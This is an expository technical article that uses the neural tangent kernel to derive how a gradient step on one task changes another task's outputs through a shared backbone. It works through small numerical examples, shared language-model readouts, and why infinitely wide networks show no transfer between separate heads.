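# Neural tangent kernel analysis of transfer between tasks that share a network backbone

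## Shared backbones, gradient descent and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. When several tasks share a network, they usually have most of those parameters in common, so training on one task also changes the outputs for the others. Researchers can calculate that change with the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs computed from the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Its value is the effect that a small training step on one input has on the output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to study extremely wide networks, where it behaves very simply. Researchers now also compute it in ordinary networks to describe the effect of the next small training step.

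### One backbone, two heads

The layers that all tasks share form the backbone. It turns an input x, say an image, into a list of numbers g(x), the feature vector. Each task then has its own head, a matrix that turns the features into that task's outputs:

f₁(x) = W₁ g(x) and f₂(x) = W₂ g(x)

In a classifier, the outputs are logits, raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. In practice, a head can be slightly deeper than one matrix. *NTKMTL* (2025), which proposes a method for training tasks together, describes the task-specific part as one or two layers with far fewer parameters than the shared part. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use linear heads on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One head gives ten digit scores, and the other gives outputs with no assigned meaning. Since the heads share no parameters, they can affect each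 other only through the backbone.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is half the squared error, ℓ = ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, lists its partial derivatives with respect to all the parameters, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose on its own. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

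θ(new) = θ − η ∇ℓ

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η for the learning rate, a small positive number. Practical training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, but the analysis needs only one, because the effects of several examples add up to first order. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, starts with a gradient step on one input, the update input x, and measures its effect on another, the observed input x′.

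A network small enough to check by hand shows the interference. Its input is a single number x, its backbone is a single weight w, and its heads are single weights a and b, so f₁(x) = a·w·x and f₂(x) = b·w·x. The weights start at w = 1, a = 2 and b = −1, and we take one gradient descent step on the first task at x = 1, where the output is 2 and the target is 3. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 − 3 = −1, so the gradient is −2 for w, −1 for a and 0 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises to 1.02 and a to 2.01, while b does not change. At x′ = 2, the first task's output goes from 4 to 4.1004. The second task's output goes from −2 to −2.04, even though the step used no example from that task. Whether this is an improvement depends on the second task's target.

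Three common procedures put networks in this position. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on new, usually narrower data. The kernel helps to estimate how the new examples will affect behaviour they were not meant to change. Joint training minimises one loss over the data of all tasks. According to *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026), this is the most widespread form of multi-task learning, though sharing parameters may make harmful interactions more likely. The kernel helps to identify which tasks improve each other and which interfere. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the student is trained on random noise to copy only the outputs with no assigned meaning. It still becomes better at classifying digits, and they use the kernel to explain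 this effect.

### From a gradient step to the kernel

For a network with k outputs and p parameters, the Jacobian J(x) is the k × p matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. With a single output, it is one row, ∇f(x), which is the gradient of the output rather than of the loss.

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function by a straight one that agrees with it, in value and slope, at a chosen point. If the parameters move from θ to θ + δ, the output at the observed input becomes

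f(x′; θ + δ) ≈ f(x′; θ) + ∇f(x′) · δ

where the dot is an inner product: multiply matching entries and add the results. The error is of the order of the squared length of δ, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. Only the dependence on the parameters becomes linear here. The network can remain as nonlinear as it likes in its inputs.

Now let δ be a gradient step on the update input x. The loss depends on the parameters only through the output f(x), so the chain rule gives ∇ℓ = ℓ′ ∇f(x), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The step is therefore δ = −η ℓ′ ∇f(x). Putting this into the expansion gives the equation on which everything else rests:

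change in f(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) ℓ′, with K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

K is the tangent kernel. It is large when the parameters that strongly affect the output at x also strongly affect the output at x′, in the same direction. It is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, in which case a small step on x does not change the prediction at x′. The loss derivative sets the direction and strength of the update, and it is the only term that depends on the target. For classifiers, Ren adds a factor that converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probabilities.

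In the small example, the gradient of f₁ at x with respect to w and a is (2x, x), so K(x′, x) = 5x′x and K(2, 1) = 10. The predicted change is −0.01 × 10 × (−1) = 0.1, and the true change is 0.1004. With a learning rate ten times larger, 0.1, the predicted change is 1.0 and the true change is 1.04, so the error grows by a factor of 100, from 0.0004 to 0.04.

With several outputs, the kernel becomes a matrix, K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ, and ℓ′ becomes a vector with one entry per output. If the outputs belong to two tasks, some entries of the matrix pair an output of one task with an output of the other, and these entries account for the change of −0.04 in the second task above.

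For a single output, the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for n inputs form an n × n kernel matrix. This matrix is symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means that for any numbers c₁, …, cₙ the sum of all the products cᵢ cⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at least zero. The sum cannot be negative because it equals the squared length of the vector c₁∇f(x₁) + … + cₙ∇f(xₙ).

This matters for training because the numbers c can be the loss derivatives at the n inputs. To first order, a gradient step on all n inputs then changes their total loss by −η times the sum, so a small enough step cannot raise the total, although the loss on some inputs may rise. The sum can be zero because the kernel matrix is only positive semidefinite. A nonzero c that makes it zero is a zero direction of the matrix, and a small gradient step cannot change the combination of outputs with those coefficients. In the small network, the kernel matrix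 for the inputs 1 and 2 has the rows (5, 10) and (10, 20), and c = (2, −1) gives 20 − 40 + 20 = 0. The corresponding combination, 2f₁(1) − f₁(2), never changes because this network gives twice the output for twice the input whatever its weights are.

### The theorem of Jacot and colleagues

The kernel equation covers only one step, because each step changes the parameters, which changes the gradients and therefore K. Predicting a whole training run from the starting point requires knowing, at least approximately, how K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in one limit K stays constant.

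The setting is a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. The initial weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each layer divides its weighted sums by √n, where n is the width of the previous layer. The hidden widths go to infinity one layer after another. Before training, if the slope of the nonlinearity is bounded, the kernel converges in probability to a fixed function of its two inputs, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. Two networks with different random seeds therefore have the same kernel in the limit. During gradient descent in continuous time, the kernel keeps that limit throughout any fixed period of training if the nonlinearity also has a bounded second derivative and the loss derivatives, accumulated over that period, stay bounded.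 Squared error automatically meets the last condition.

A very wide network can learn even though its kernel barely changes during training. Yang and Hu (2020) work through the scaling for one hidden layer of n neurons in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. A training step shifts each neuron's activation by an amount of order 1/√n, and the weight from that neuron to the output is also of order 1/√n, so each shift changes the output by an amount of order 1/n. The gradient aligns these n contributions, so they add up to an output change of order one. The kernel is an average over neurons, so its change is at most of order 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows.

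When the kernel is constant and the loss is squared error, the difference between the network's outputs and their targets splits into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Errors along the first direction, which is almost the constant function, should shrink about forty times faster than errors along the second.

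*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the theorem for squared error and discrete gradient steps, as long as the learning rate stays below a threshold that depends on the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. It also showed that the gap between the network and its linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting parameters, stays of order 1/√n or smaller throughout training. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) extended the part of the theorem about initialisation to practically all standard architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers.

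### Limiting and empirical kernels

The theorem is about the limiting kernel, which no actual network has. A finite network instead has an empirical tangent kernel, which is the same product of Jacobians evaluated at the current parameters. Anyone with access to the weights can compute it before, during or after training. It depends on the random seed and on what the network has learned so far, and it generally changes during training.

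Jacot and colleagues plotted this for networks of depth four, with ten random initialisations at each of two widths. At width 500 the kernel varied visibly between seeds and "inflated" over 200 training steps. At width 10,000 it varied less and stayed almost fixed. (They used the ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, x), whose kink at zero puts it outside the smoothness assumption of their own theorem, though they did not think the assumption strictly necessary.)

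The empirical kernel is better than the limiting kernel for making predictions about a particular network. Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images, and the empirical kernel at initialisation predicted the course of training more accurately than the limiting one. They explain that, for a network of width n, the empirical kernel's drift during training falls roughly as 1/n, whereas its initial distance from the limiting kernel falls only as 1/√n. At realistic widths, the limiting kernel can therefore be inaccurate mainly because it describes an infinitely wide network rather than the one being trained.

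The one-step equation with the empirical kernel holds at any width, provided the network is smooth enough and the step is small enough. The fact that real networks are not infinitely wide is therefore no objection to a one-step calculation, but it is a serious objection to computing the kernel once and extrapolating over thousands of steps.

### The kernel regime and feature learning

Such extrapolation is safe in the kernel regime, where the tangent kernel stays nearly constant and the linearised model follows the real network closely. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and show that large width is only one way to produce it. Another is to multiply the model's output by a large factor α, which works for almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero. The parameters then need to move only about 1/α as far to produce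 the same change in output, and the Jacobian hardly changes over so short a distance. In their experiments, standard convolutional networks for image recognition did worse when scaling forced them into this regime, which is evidence against lazy training as an explanation of why deep learning works.

The alternative is feature learning, in which the features g(x), and the kernel with them, change substantially. Yang and Hu define feature learning in the infinite-width limit as a change in single coordinates of the feature vector that does not shrink as the network widens. They proved that, within a broad family of ways to scale weights and learning rates, every stable, non-trivial limit shows either feature learning or kernel behaviour, but not both. In a kernel limit, pretraining a network and then attaching a new head does no better than starting from random weights, even if fine-tuning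 adjusts the whole network. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes that features are absent in kernel limits. It argues that vanishingly small changes in many neurons add up, and that one can define features that capture this joint change. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a feature.

The dichotomy applies to limits, and finite networks can fall anywhere in between. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, judge that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit, with a kernel that evolves towards the target function. The kernel approximation looks more plausible for fine-tuning, because the parameters of a pretrained model often move very little. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning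 often follows kernel dynamics when a prompt recasts the task as predicting a missing word, which is close to what the model did in pretraining. There can be exceptions, so predicting more than a few training steps requires testing whether the kernel stays constant in the network at hand.

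## Deriving the kernel between two tasks

The cross-task kernel consists of the tangent kernel entries that pair an output of one task with an output of the other. It determines how a small gradient step on one task changes the other task's outputs. With linear heads, the cross-task kernel is a product of three matrices, one for each head and one between them for the backbone. An analyst can therefore trace a transfer effect, or its absence, to a particular part of the network.

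### The effect of one step

Let h be the output of the task that we train and z the output of the task that we only observe. (The letters are those of Li and colleagues.) Both outputs come from the same feature vector:

z(x) = W_z g(x) and h(x) = W_h g(x)

If the backbone produces d features, and z and h have m and n entries, then W_z is an m × d matrix and W_h is an n × d matrix. We take a gradient step on h at the update input x_u and want to know the change in z at the observed input x_o.

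The derivation is the one for a single output, with Jacobians in place of gradients. Let r be the derivative of the loss with respect to h(x_u), a vector with n entries. For half the squared error, r is h(x_u) minus the target. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of target probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is J_h(x_u)ᵀ r, where J_h is the Jacobian of h, so gradient descent moves the parameters by

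δ = −η J_h(x_u)ᵀ r

To first order, z(x_o) changes by J_z(x_o) δ, so

change in z(x_o) ≈ −η K_zh(x_o, x_u) r, with K_zh(x_o, x_u) = J_z(x_o) J_h(x_u)ᵀ

The cross-task kernel K_zh is an m × n matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of zᵢ at x_o and the gradient of hⱼ at x_u. If the entry is positive, a step that corrects hⱼ upwards at x_u also raises zᵢ at x_o. The equation does not contain the observed task's labels, so it also applies to outputs that have no labels.

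The first-order expansion is the only approximation. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the single-task version and give the error as on the order of η² times the squared norm of the Jacobian at x_u.

### Why separate heads contribute nothing directly

The parameters consist of the backbone parameters φ and the parameters of the two heads. The product of Jacobians is a sum over all parameters, so each of these three groups contributes its own term to the kernel. Let J_g(x) be the Jacobian of the features with respect to φ.

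| Parameters | Derivative of z at x_o | Derivative of h at x_u | Contribution to K_zh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone φ | W_z J_g(x_o) | W_h J_g(x_u) | W_z J_g(x_o) J_g(x_u)ᵀ W_hᵀ |
| Head W_z | not zero | 0 | 0 |
| Head W_h | 0 | not zero | 0 |

A parameter contributes only if it affects both outputs. No entry of W_h has any effect on z, and no entry of W_z has any effect on h, so both heads drop out of the sum. What remains is

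K_zh(x_o, x_u) = W_z K_g(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ, with K_g(x_o, x_u) = J_g(x_o) J_g(x_u)ᵀ

K_g is the feature kernel, a d × d matrix that describes how a step on the features at x_u changes the features at x_o. From right to left in the formula, W_hᵀ turns the error in h into a gradient for the features at x_u, K_g maps the resulting step to a change in the features at x_o, and W_z converts that change into a change in z. If any of these matrices is zero, or if one maps the previous one's output to zero, the step leaves z unchanged to first order.

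The smallest case is the network with one shared weight w and heads a = 2 and b = −1. Its feature is w·x, so the feature kernel is x_o·x_u, which is 2 for the inputs 2 and 1. The cross-task kernel is (−1) × 2 × 2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.01 and r = −1, the second task's output changes by −0.04, which matches the direct update.

Within a single task the kernel has an extra term. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) derives it for any network that ends in a linear layer:

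K_hh(x_o, x_u) = W_h K_g(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ + (g(x_o) · g(x_u)) I

where I is the identity matrix. The second term comes from training the head. The derivative of an output with respect to its own row of W_h is the feature vector, and the derivative with respect to every other row is zero. Between separate heads this term is missing, even if W_z and W_h happen to contain the same numbers, because a step that changes one matrix leaves the other where it was.

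The factorisation also predicts the effect of freezing parts of the network. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the kernel as a sum over layers in which each layer has its own learning rate. Freezing a layer sets its rate to zero, so K_zh stays the same if we freeze the heads and becomes zero if we freeze the backbone.

Li and colleagues tested both freezing the heads and freezing the backbone on their digit classifier. A student trained only on the auxiliary outputs reached 75.16% accuracy on the digits, compared with 73.11% with frozen heads and 8.37% with a frozen backbone. The last figure is exactly the accuracy of an untrained student, but it is weak evidence for the theory because no parameter that affects the digit scores can change in that condition, however long the training lasts. The small gap between 75.16% and 73.11% is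 more informative. It indicates that changes to the heads mattered little in this network even over a whole training run, although they could have had an indirect effect, because each step changes W_h and therefore the cross-task kernel at the next step.

When the heads have more than one layer, the kernel uses the derivatives of the head outputs with respect to the features, evaluated at x_o and x_u respectively, in place of W_z and W_h. The separate heads still add no direct term to the kernel.

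*NTKMTL* arranges the kernels of k jointly trained tasks in a grid of blocks, with the ordinary kernel of each task on the diagonal and the cross-task kernels elsewhere. The block for tasks i and j is the transpose of the block for j and i. The grid as a whole is positive semi-definite, like any tangent kernel, but this does not extend to a block off the diagonal, which need not even be square. Its entries can have either sign, so a step that reduces the loss of one task can easily raise that of another. Their size does have a limit. For tasks with one output each, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

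K_zh(x_o, x_u)² ≤ K_zz(x_o, x_o) × K_hh(x_u, x_u)

An output that responds only weakly to the parameters is therefore also hard to disturb from another task.

### A two-by-two example

Let the backbone be g(x) = Bx, where B is a 2 × 2 matrix initialized to I. The heads are the frozen row vectors w_z = (1, 1) and w_h = (1, −0.5). The update input is x_u = (1, 0) and the observed input is x_o = (1, 1). The loss is ½(h − target)², the target is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1.

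Each feature depends on its own row of B, and its derivative with respect to that row is the input. The feature kernel is therefore (x_o · x_u) I, which here is simply I, and the cross-task kernel is

K_zh = (w_z · w_h)(x_o · x_u) = (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5

At the start, h(x_u) = 1, so r = 1 − 2 = −1. The predicted change in z is −0.1 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.05, so z should rise from 2 to 2.05.

We can check this without the kernel by updating B directly. The gradient of the loss with respect to B is r times the outer product of w_h and x_u, a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Subtracting a tenth of it from I gives a new B with rows (1.1, 0) and (−0.05, 1). The features at x_o are now (1.1, 0.95), and their sum, z, is 2.05. The kernel's prediction is exact because z is linear in B when the heads are fixed. The trained output h(x_u) rises from 1 to 1.125, so in this example the side effect on z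 is 40% as large as the intended change in h(x_u).

Other heads and targets give different results:

| w_h | Target | h(x_u) | r | K_zh | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With w_h = (−1, 0.5) and a target of 0, the loss derivative is still −1, so the step again pushes h upwards. But the kernel has changed sign, so z falls to 1.95. If the target is −2 instead, z rises again. This case reverses the signs of both the head and the target in the original example, which is equivalent to renaming h as −h and so cannot affect z. The sign of a cross-task kernel is therefore meaningful for transfer only in combination with the loss derivative.

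The head (1, −1) is orthogonal to w_z. The step changes the features at x_o from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), but their sum stays at 2. This cancellation depends on the feature kernel being a multiple of the identity. If the backbone doubled its first feature after multiplying by B, the feature kernel would have 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the same orthogonal heads would give a cross-task kernel of 4 − 1 = 3. Comparing the head weights alone is therefore not enough to rule out interference.

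If we also train w_h, the first step still takes z to 2.05, but it moves w_h from (1, −0.5) to (1.1, −0.5). This raises the inner product of the heads from 0.5 to 0.6, which strengthens the effect of the next step.

### From the kernel to gradient alignment

To tell whether a change in z is an improvement, let ℓ_z be the observed task's loss at x_o and r_z the derivative of that loss with respect to z(x_o). To first order, the loss changes by r_z times the change in z, so

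change in ℓ_z(x_o) ≈ −η r_zᵀ K_zh(x_o, x_u) r = −η ∇ℓ_z(x_o) · ∇ℓ_h(x_u)

where ℓ_h is the loss of the trained task. The two forms are equal because ∇ℓ_z is J_zᵀ r_z and ∇ℓ_h is J_hᵀ r. The inner product of the two loss gradients is their gradient alignment. If it is positive, a small step on one task lowers the loss of the other. With batches, the same equation holds for the averaged gradients, whose inner product is the average over all pairs of one input from each task. Helpful and harmful pairs can cancel in it.

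In the two-by-two example, suppose the target for z is 3. Then r_z is −1, the alignment is 0.5, and the predicted change in the loss is −0.05. The actual loss falls from 0.5 to 0.45125. If the target is 1 instead, the kernel and the change in z are the same, but r_z is +1 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.55125.

Now let the target be 2, which z already equals. The loss derivative is zero, so the alignment is too, but the step still moves z to 2.05. A zero alignment can therefore mean either that the step doesn't change the observed task's output, or only that the task currently has no error. The cross-task kernel is more useful for behaviour that a model already gets right, because it gives the shift in the output even when the first-order change in the loss is zero.

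Gradient alignment takes much less computation than the kernel, and researchers often use it, or something close to it, to decide which tasks to train together. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) collects each task's gradient with respect to the shared parameters, which backpropagation already computes during joint training. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) applies one task's step to the shared parameters, keeps the heads and the batch fixed, and compares the other task's loss before and after. This "lookahead" includes the second-order effects that the inner product, a linear approximation, omits.

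*ChemOPD* (2026), which builds specialist models for groups of chemistry tasks, distinguishes the raw inner product of two tasks' gradients from the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. The raw value predicts how much the loss will fall. The cosine measures only the agreement in direction, and *ChemOPD* uses it to group tasks so that those with large gradients do not dominate. However, two tasks with tiny gradients can have a cosine near one and hardly affect each other.

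An inner product is symmetric, so a step on z at x_o would change the loss of h at x_u by the same amount, given the same learning rate. To first order, two examples therefore help or harm each other equally. Measurements can still show one-sided transfer if the steps are large, if one measures the change relative to each task's current loss, or if the training and test examples differ.

### From logits to log-probabilities

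In a classifier, z is a vector of logits, and what matters is usually the probability of each class. The softmax function gives class i the probability πᵢ, which is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. The logarithm of πᵢ is therefore zᵢ minus the logarithm of that sum. Its derivative with respect to zⱼ is 1 − πⱼ if i and j are the same class and −πⱼ otherwise. In matrix form this is

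A = I − 1πᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones and π contains the probabilities at x_o. Multiplying the change in the logits by A gives the equation that Li and colleagues use:

change in log π(x_o) ≈ −η A K_zh(x_o, x_u) r

The factor A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each class's logit change. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a step on another task raises their logits by 0.05, 0.10 and 0. The weighted average is 0.055, so the log-probabilities change by −0.005, +0.045 and −0.055. The leading class becomes slightly less likely even though its logit has gone up. If all logits rise equally, the probabilities don't change.

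When the prediction is close to uniform, A subtracts the plain average. When the model assigns almost all the probability to one class, the weighted average is nearly that class's own change, so the log-probability of that class barely moves, while those of the unlikely classes can shift a lot.

A is easy to transpose by mistake. Each column of A contains a single probability, and each row sums to zero. The appendix of Ren and Sutherland's paper gives the correct formula, but the matrix written out entry by entry beside it is the transpose. A quick test for an implementation is to apply A to a vector of equal logit changes, which must give zero.

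Ren and Sutherland illustrate the single-task form with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other 4s and for similar-looking images of other digits. It barely changes the probabilities for dissimilar images. After many steps, the network assigns images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s, the digit they most resemble. A cross-task kernel can produce the same kind of spillover, but the label in the update belongs to one task and the probabilities that change belong to another.

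### The shared readout of a language model

Language models usually have no separate heads. One readout matrix W maps the features to a logit for every token in the vocabulary, whether the model is translating, writing code or answering a question. Different tasks then correspond to different contexts and different expected tokens. Because the tasks share W as well as the backbone, the kernel between them includes the identity term that separate heads lack:

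K(x_o, x_u) = W K_g(x_o, x_u) Wᵀ + (g(x_o) · g(x_u)) I

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, use this structure to follow individual tokens. Suppose a step trains the model to predict token y_u in context x_u, and we observe the probability of token y_o in context x_o. Let q_u be the vector with a one at y_u and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's predicted probabilities in context x_u. Define q_o in the same way for y_o and x_o. Then q_u is the negative of the loss derivative r, and q_o is the row of A that belongs to y_o. Putting q_o and q_u on either side of the kernel gives

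change in log π(y_o) ≈ η [ (q_o · q_u)(g(x_o) · g(x_u)) + (Wᵀq_o)ᵀ K_g(x_o, x_u) (Wᵀq_u) ]

The sign is positive because the step raises a log-probability instead of lowering a loss. The first product is the readout term, the effect of changing W, and the rest is the backbone term, the effect of changing φ. The split needs no approximation beyond the first-order one. (Ren and colleagues write the readout term as (g_o·g_u)(h_o·h_u). Their g stands for q and their h for the features.)

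The readout term is large when the two contexts have similar features and the two vectors q overlap. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The observed token is A, and in its context the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so q_o = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). In the update context the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the step trains B there, q_u = (−0.6, 0.8, −0.2) and q_o · q_u = −0.18. If it trains A, q_u = (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) and q_o · q_u = +0.12. Ren and colleagues found that the features of different contexts typically have positive inner products, so the readout term usually has the same sign as q_o · q_u. When the features do have a positive inner product, training B in the update context makes A less likely in the observed context through the readout alone. Unlike with separate heads, this happens even if the backbone is frozen.

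The backbone term can link tokens whose vectors q hardly overlap, because Wᵀ maps both vectors into the feature space, where the directions of different tokens may be close. A retrieval experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, supports this distinction. For each English question, Ren and colleagues looked for translations by ranking candidates in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish by their predicted effect. Ranking by the readout term alone found the right candidate for 48.8% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 44.5% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the backbone term, approximated using only forward passes, raised this to 62.5% and 60.0%. On benchmarks where related examples shared most of their output tokens, ranking by the readout term was already close to perfect, and adding the backbone term made almost no difference.

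The relative size of the two terms depends partly on how much of q remains after multiplication by Wᵀ. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of features, so most directions in logit space have no effect on the backbone. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured how much of the logit gradient Wᵀ removes in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The removed component has 95 to 99% of the full gradient's length, so by Pythagoras the perpendicular component that remains has roughly 14 to 31%. These percentages do not give the backbone term's share of the total effect, because the feature kernel sums over all backbone parameters and can be large.

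The component that Wᵀ removes still trains the readout. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) left it out of the readout's update in a small byte-level model while keeping the backbone's gradient intact, and the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. In a kernel analysis, this component enters only through the readout term, so computing the kernel over the backbone parameters alone, perhaps to save memory, leaves out part of the transfer.

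Godey and Artzi go further and argue that limiting the rank of the gradient that reaches the backbone makes training inefficient. They trained two-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the readout, and the rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about sixteen times sooner. Murugan objects that a low-rank readout also limits which predictions the model can express. In a model of 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the readout raised the loss by 0.18, whereas halving only the rank of the gradient that reaches the backbone raised it by 0.06. This model is almost a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's, so the result does not settle what happens in larger models. The split into readout and backbone terms is valid on either view.

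Many language models use the same matrix for the readout and for the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Because this matrix affects the output through both uses, the inner product of its gradients has three additional terms: one from the input side alone and two that pair the input side with the output side. Including these terms changed the results only modestly in the models that Ren and colleagues tested.

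The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Adam and its variant AdamW, which are standard for language models, give each parameter its own step size. If P is the diagonal matrix of these step sizes relative to η, the kernel becomes J(x_o) P J(x_u)ᵀ. Separate heads still contribute nothing, because a diagonal matrix does not mix their parameters, and the split for a shared readout keeps its form. But the weighting of terms within each sum changes, so a kernel computed for plain gradient descent can give the wrong size, and occasionally the wrong sign, for the effect of an Adam step. Adam also carries momentum from earlier batches, and AdamW shrinks the weights at every step, both of which move the outputs regardless of the current example. An experimenter can largely cancel this drift by starting twice from the same saved state, taking a step on a different example each time, and comparing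 the results.

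## Why infinitely wide networks show no transfer between separate heads

In the limit of infinite width, a gradient step on one head does not change the output of any other head. This follows from the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, but in ordinary networks separate heads do influence each other. In the digit experiment of Li and colleagues, training on the auxiliary head alone made the student substantially better than chance at classifying digits, whereas the limiting kernel predicts no change.

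For a network with several outputs, the theorem gives

K(x_o, x_u) → K_∞(x_o, x_u) I

where K_∞ has a single number as its value and I is the identity matrix, with one row per output. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states this entry by entry: the kernel between outputs i and i′ is zero unless i = i′. Two heads on one backbone are simply a network whose outputs fall into two groups. The cross-task kernel K_zh is therefore an off-diagonal block of K, and its limit is zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel also keeps this form during training, so waiting longer does not help.

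The kernel is zero between different outputs, but training an output on one image still changes that same output on other images, through K_∞. The classes of a single classifier also still affect each other, because the cross-entropy derivative for one class depends on the logits of all of them, whereas two tasks with separate losses have no such link.

### Where the zero comes from

In a backbone with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, feature i is max(0, vᵢ · x). Each weight vector vᵢ affects only feature i, so the feature kernel is diagonal. Its i-th diagonal entry is x_o · x_u if neuron i is active on both inputs, and zero otherwise. If each head has one output, with weight rows w_z and w_h, the cross-task kernel is x_o · x_u times the sum of w_z,i w_h,i over the neurons active on both inputs.

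Let the head weights be independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n. This is the theorem's scaling, with the factor 1/√n absorbed into the weights. If every neuron is active, the sum is the inner product of the two rows. Each of its n terms has mean zero and variance 1/n², so the total has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.0625 at n = 256 and about 0.016 at n = 4096. The inner product of a row with itself is a sum of n squares that average 1/n, so it is about 1 at both widths.

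With ReLU, only about half the neurons are active on a given input. For x_o = x_u and n = 256, the sum between heads then has 128 terms and a standard deviation of 0.044, while the sum for a row with itself is about 0.5. The ratio is 0.088, compared with 0.0625 if all 256 neurons were active. The ratio depends on the number of neurons that carry the update, which can be well below n.

Jacot and colleagues prove the general case by induction on depth, starting from a network without hidden layers, where the kernel between different outputs is exactly zero. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) also sets out this base case. In a deeper network, the backbone's contribution is a double sum over pairs of neurons in the last hidden layer. As the earlier layers widen, the kernel between different neurons vanishes, leaving only the terms that pair a neuron with itself. By the law of large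 numbers, the average of w_z,i w_h,i then converges to its expected value, zero. In a finite deep network, pairs of different neurons also contribute. Each of their kernel entries is of order 1/√n, but there are about n² of them with random signs, and together they add another term of order 1/√n to K_zh.

A finite network therefore has a nonzero cross-task kernel even before training, but the kernel's sign depends on the random seed, so averaging over many seeds would hide the effect in each of them.

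### Joint training with a fixed kernel

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, extend the argument from single steps to the functions that training finally produces. By their definition, a model cannot benefit from multi-task learning if removing the data of all other tasks never changes what it learns for the remaining one. They prove that this holds for regression with any fixed kernel and independent outputs. Such regression minimises the training loss plus the squared norm of the function, a penalty that depends on the kernel. Both the loss and the penalty are sums with one term per task, so each task can be minimised separately, without the other tasks' data. According to Heiss and colleagues, Radford Neal knew of the problem in 1996 and suggested a special prior distribution for the weights to avoid it.

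Tasks do interact in infinitely wide ReLU networks whose weights minimise the training loss plus λ times the sum of all squared weights. In these networks, the hidden layers adapt to the data. Each neuron has a vector v of input weights and a vector w of output weights, one per task. Multiplying v by a positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so at the optimum the two are scaled to minimise the penalty |v|² + |w|², which then equals 2|v||w|. Because |w| is the square root of a sum over tasks, this penalty does not split into a separate term for each task. Raising the first entry of (0, 100, 100) to 1 increases the vector's length by only 0.0035, whereas raising the first entry of (0, 0, 0) to 1 increases it by 1. A task therefore adds little to the penalty when it uses a neuron that other tasks already use heavily.

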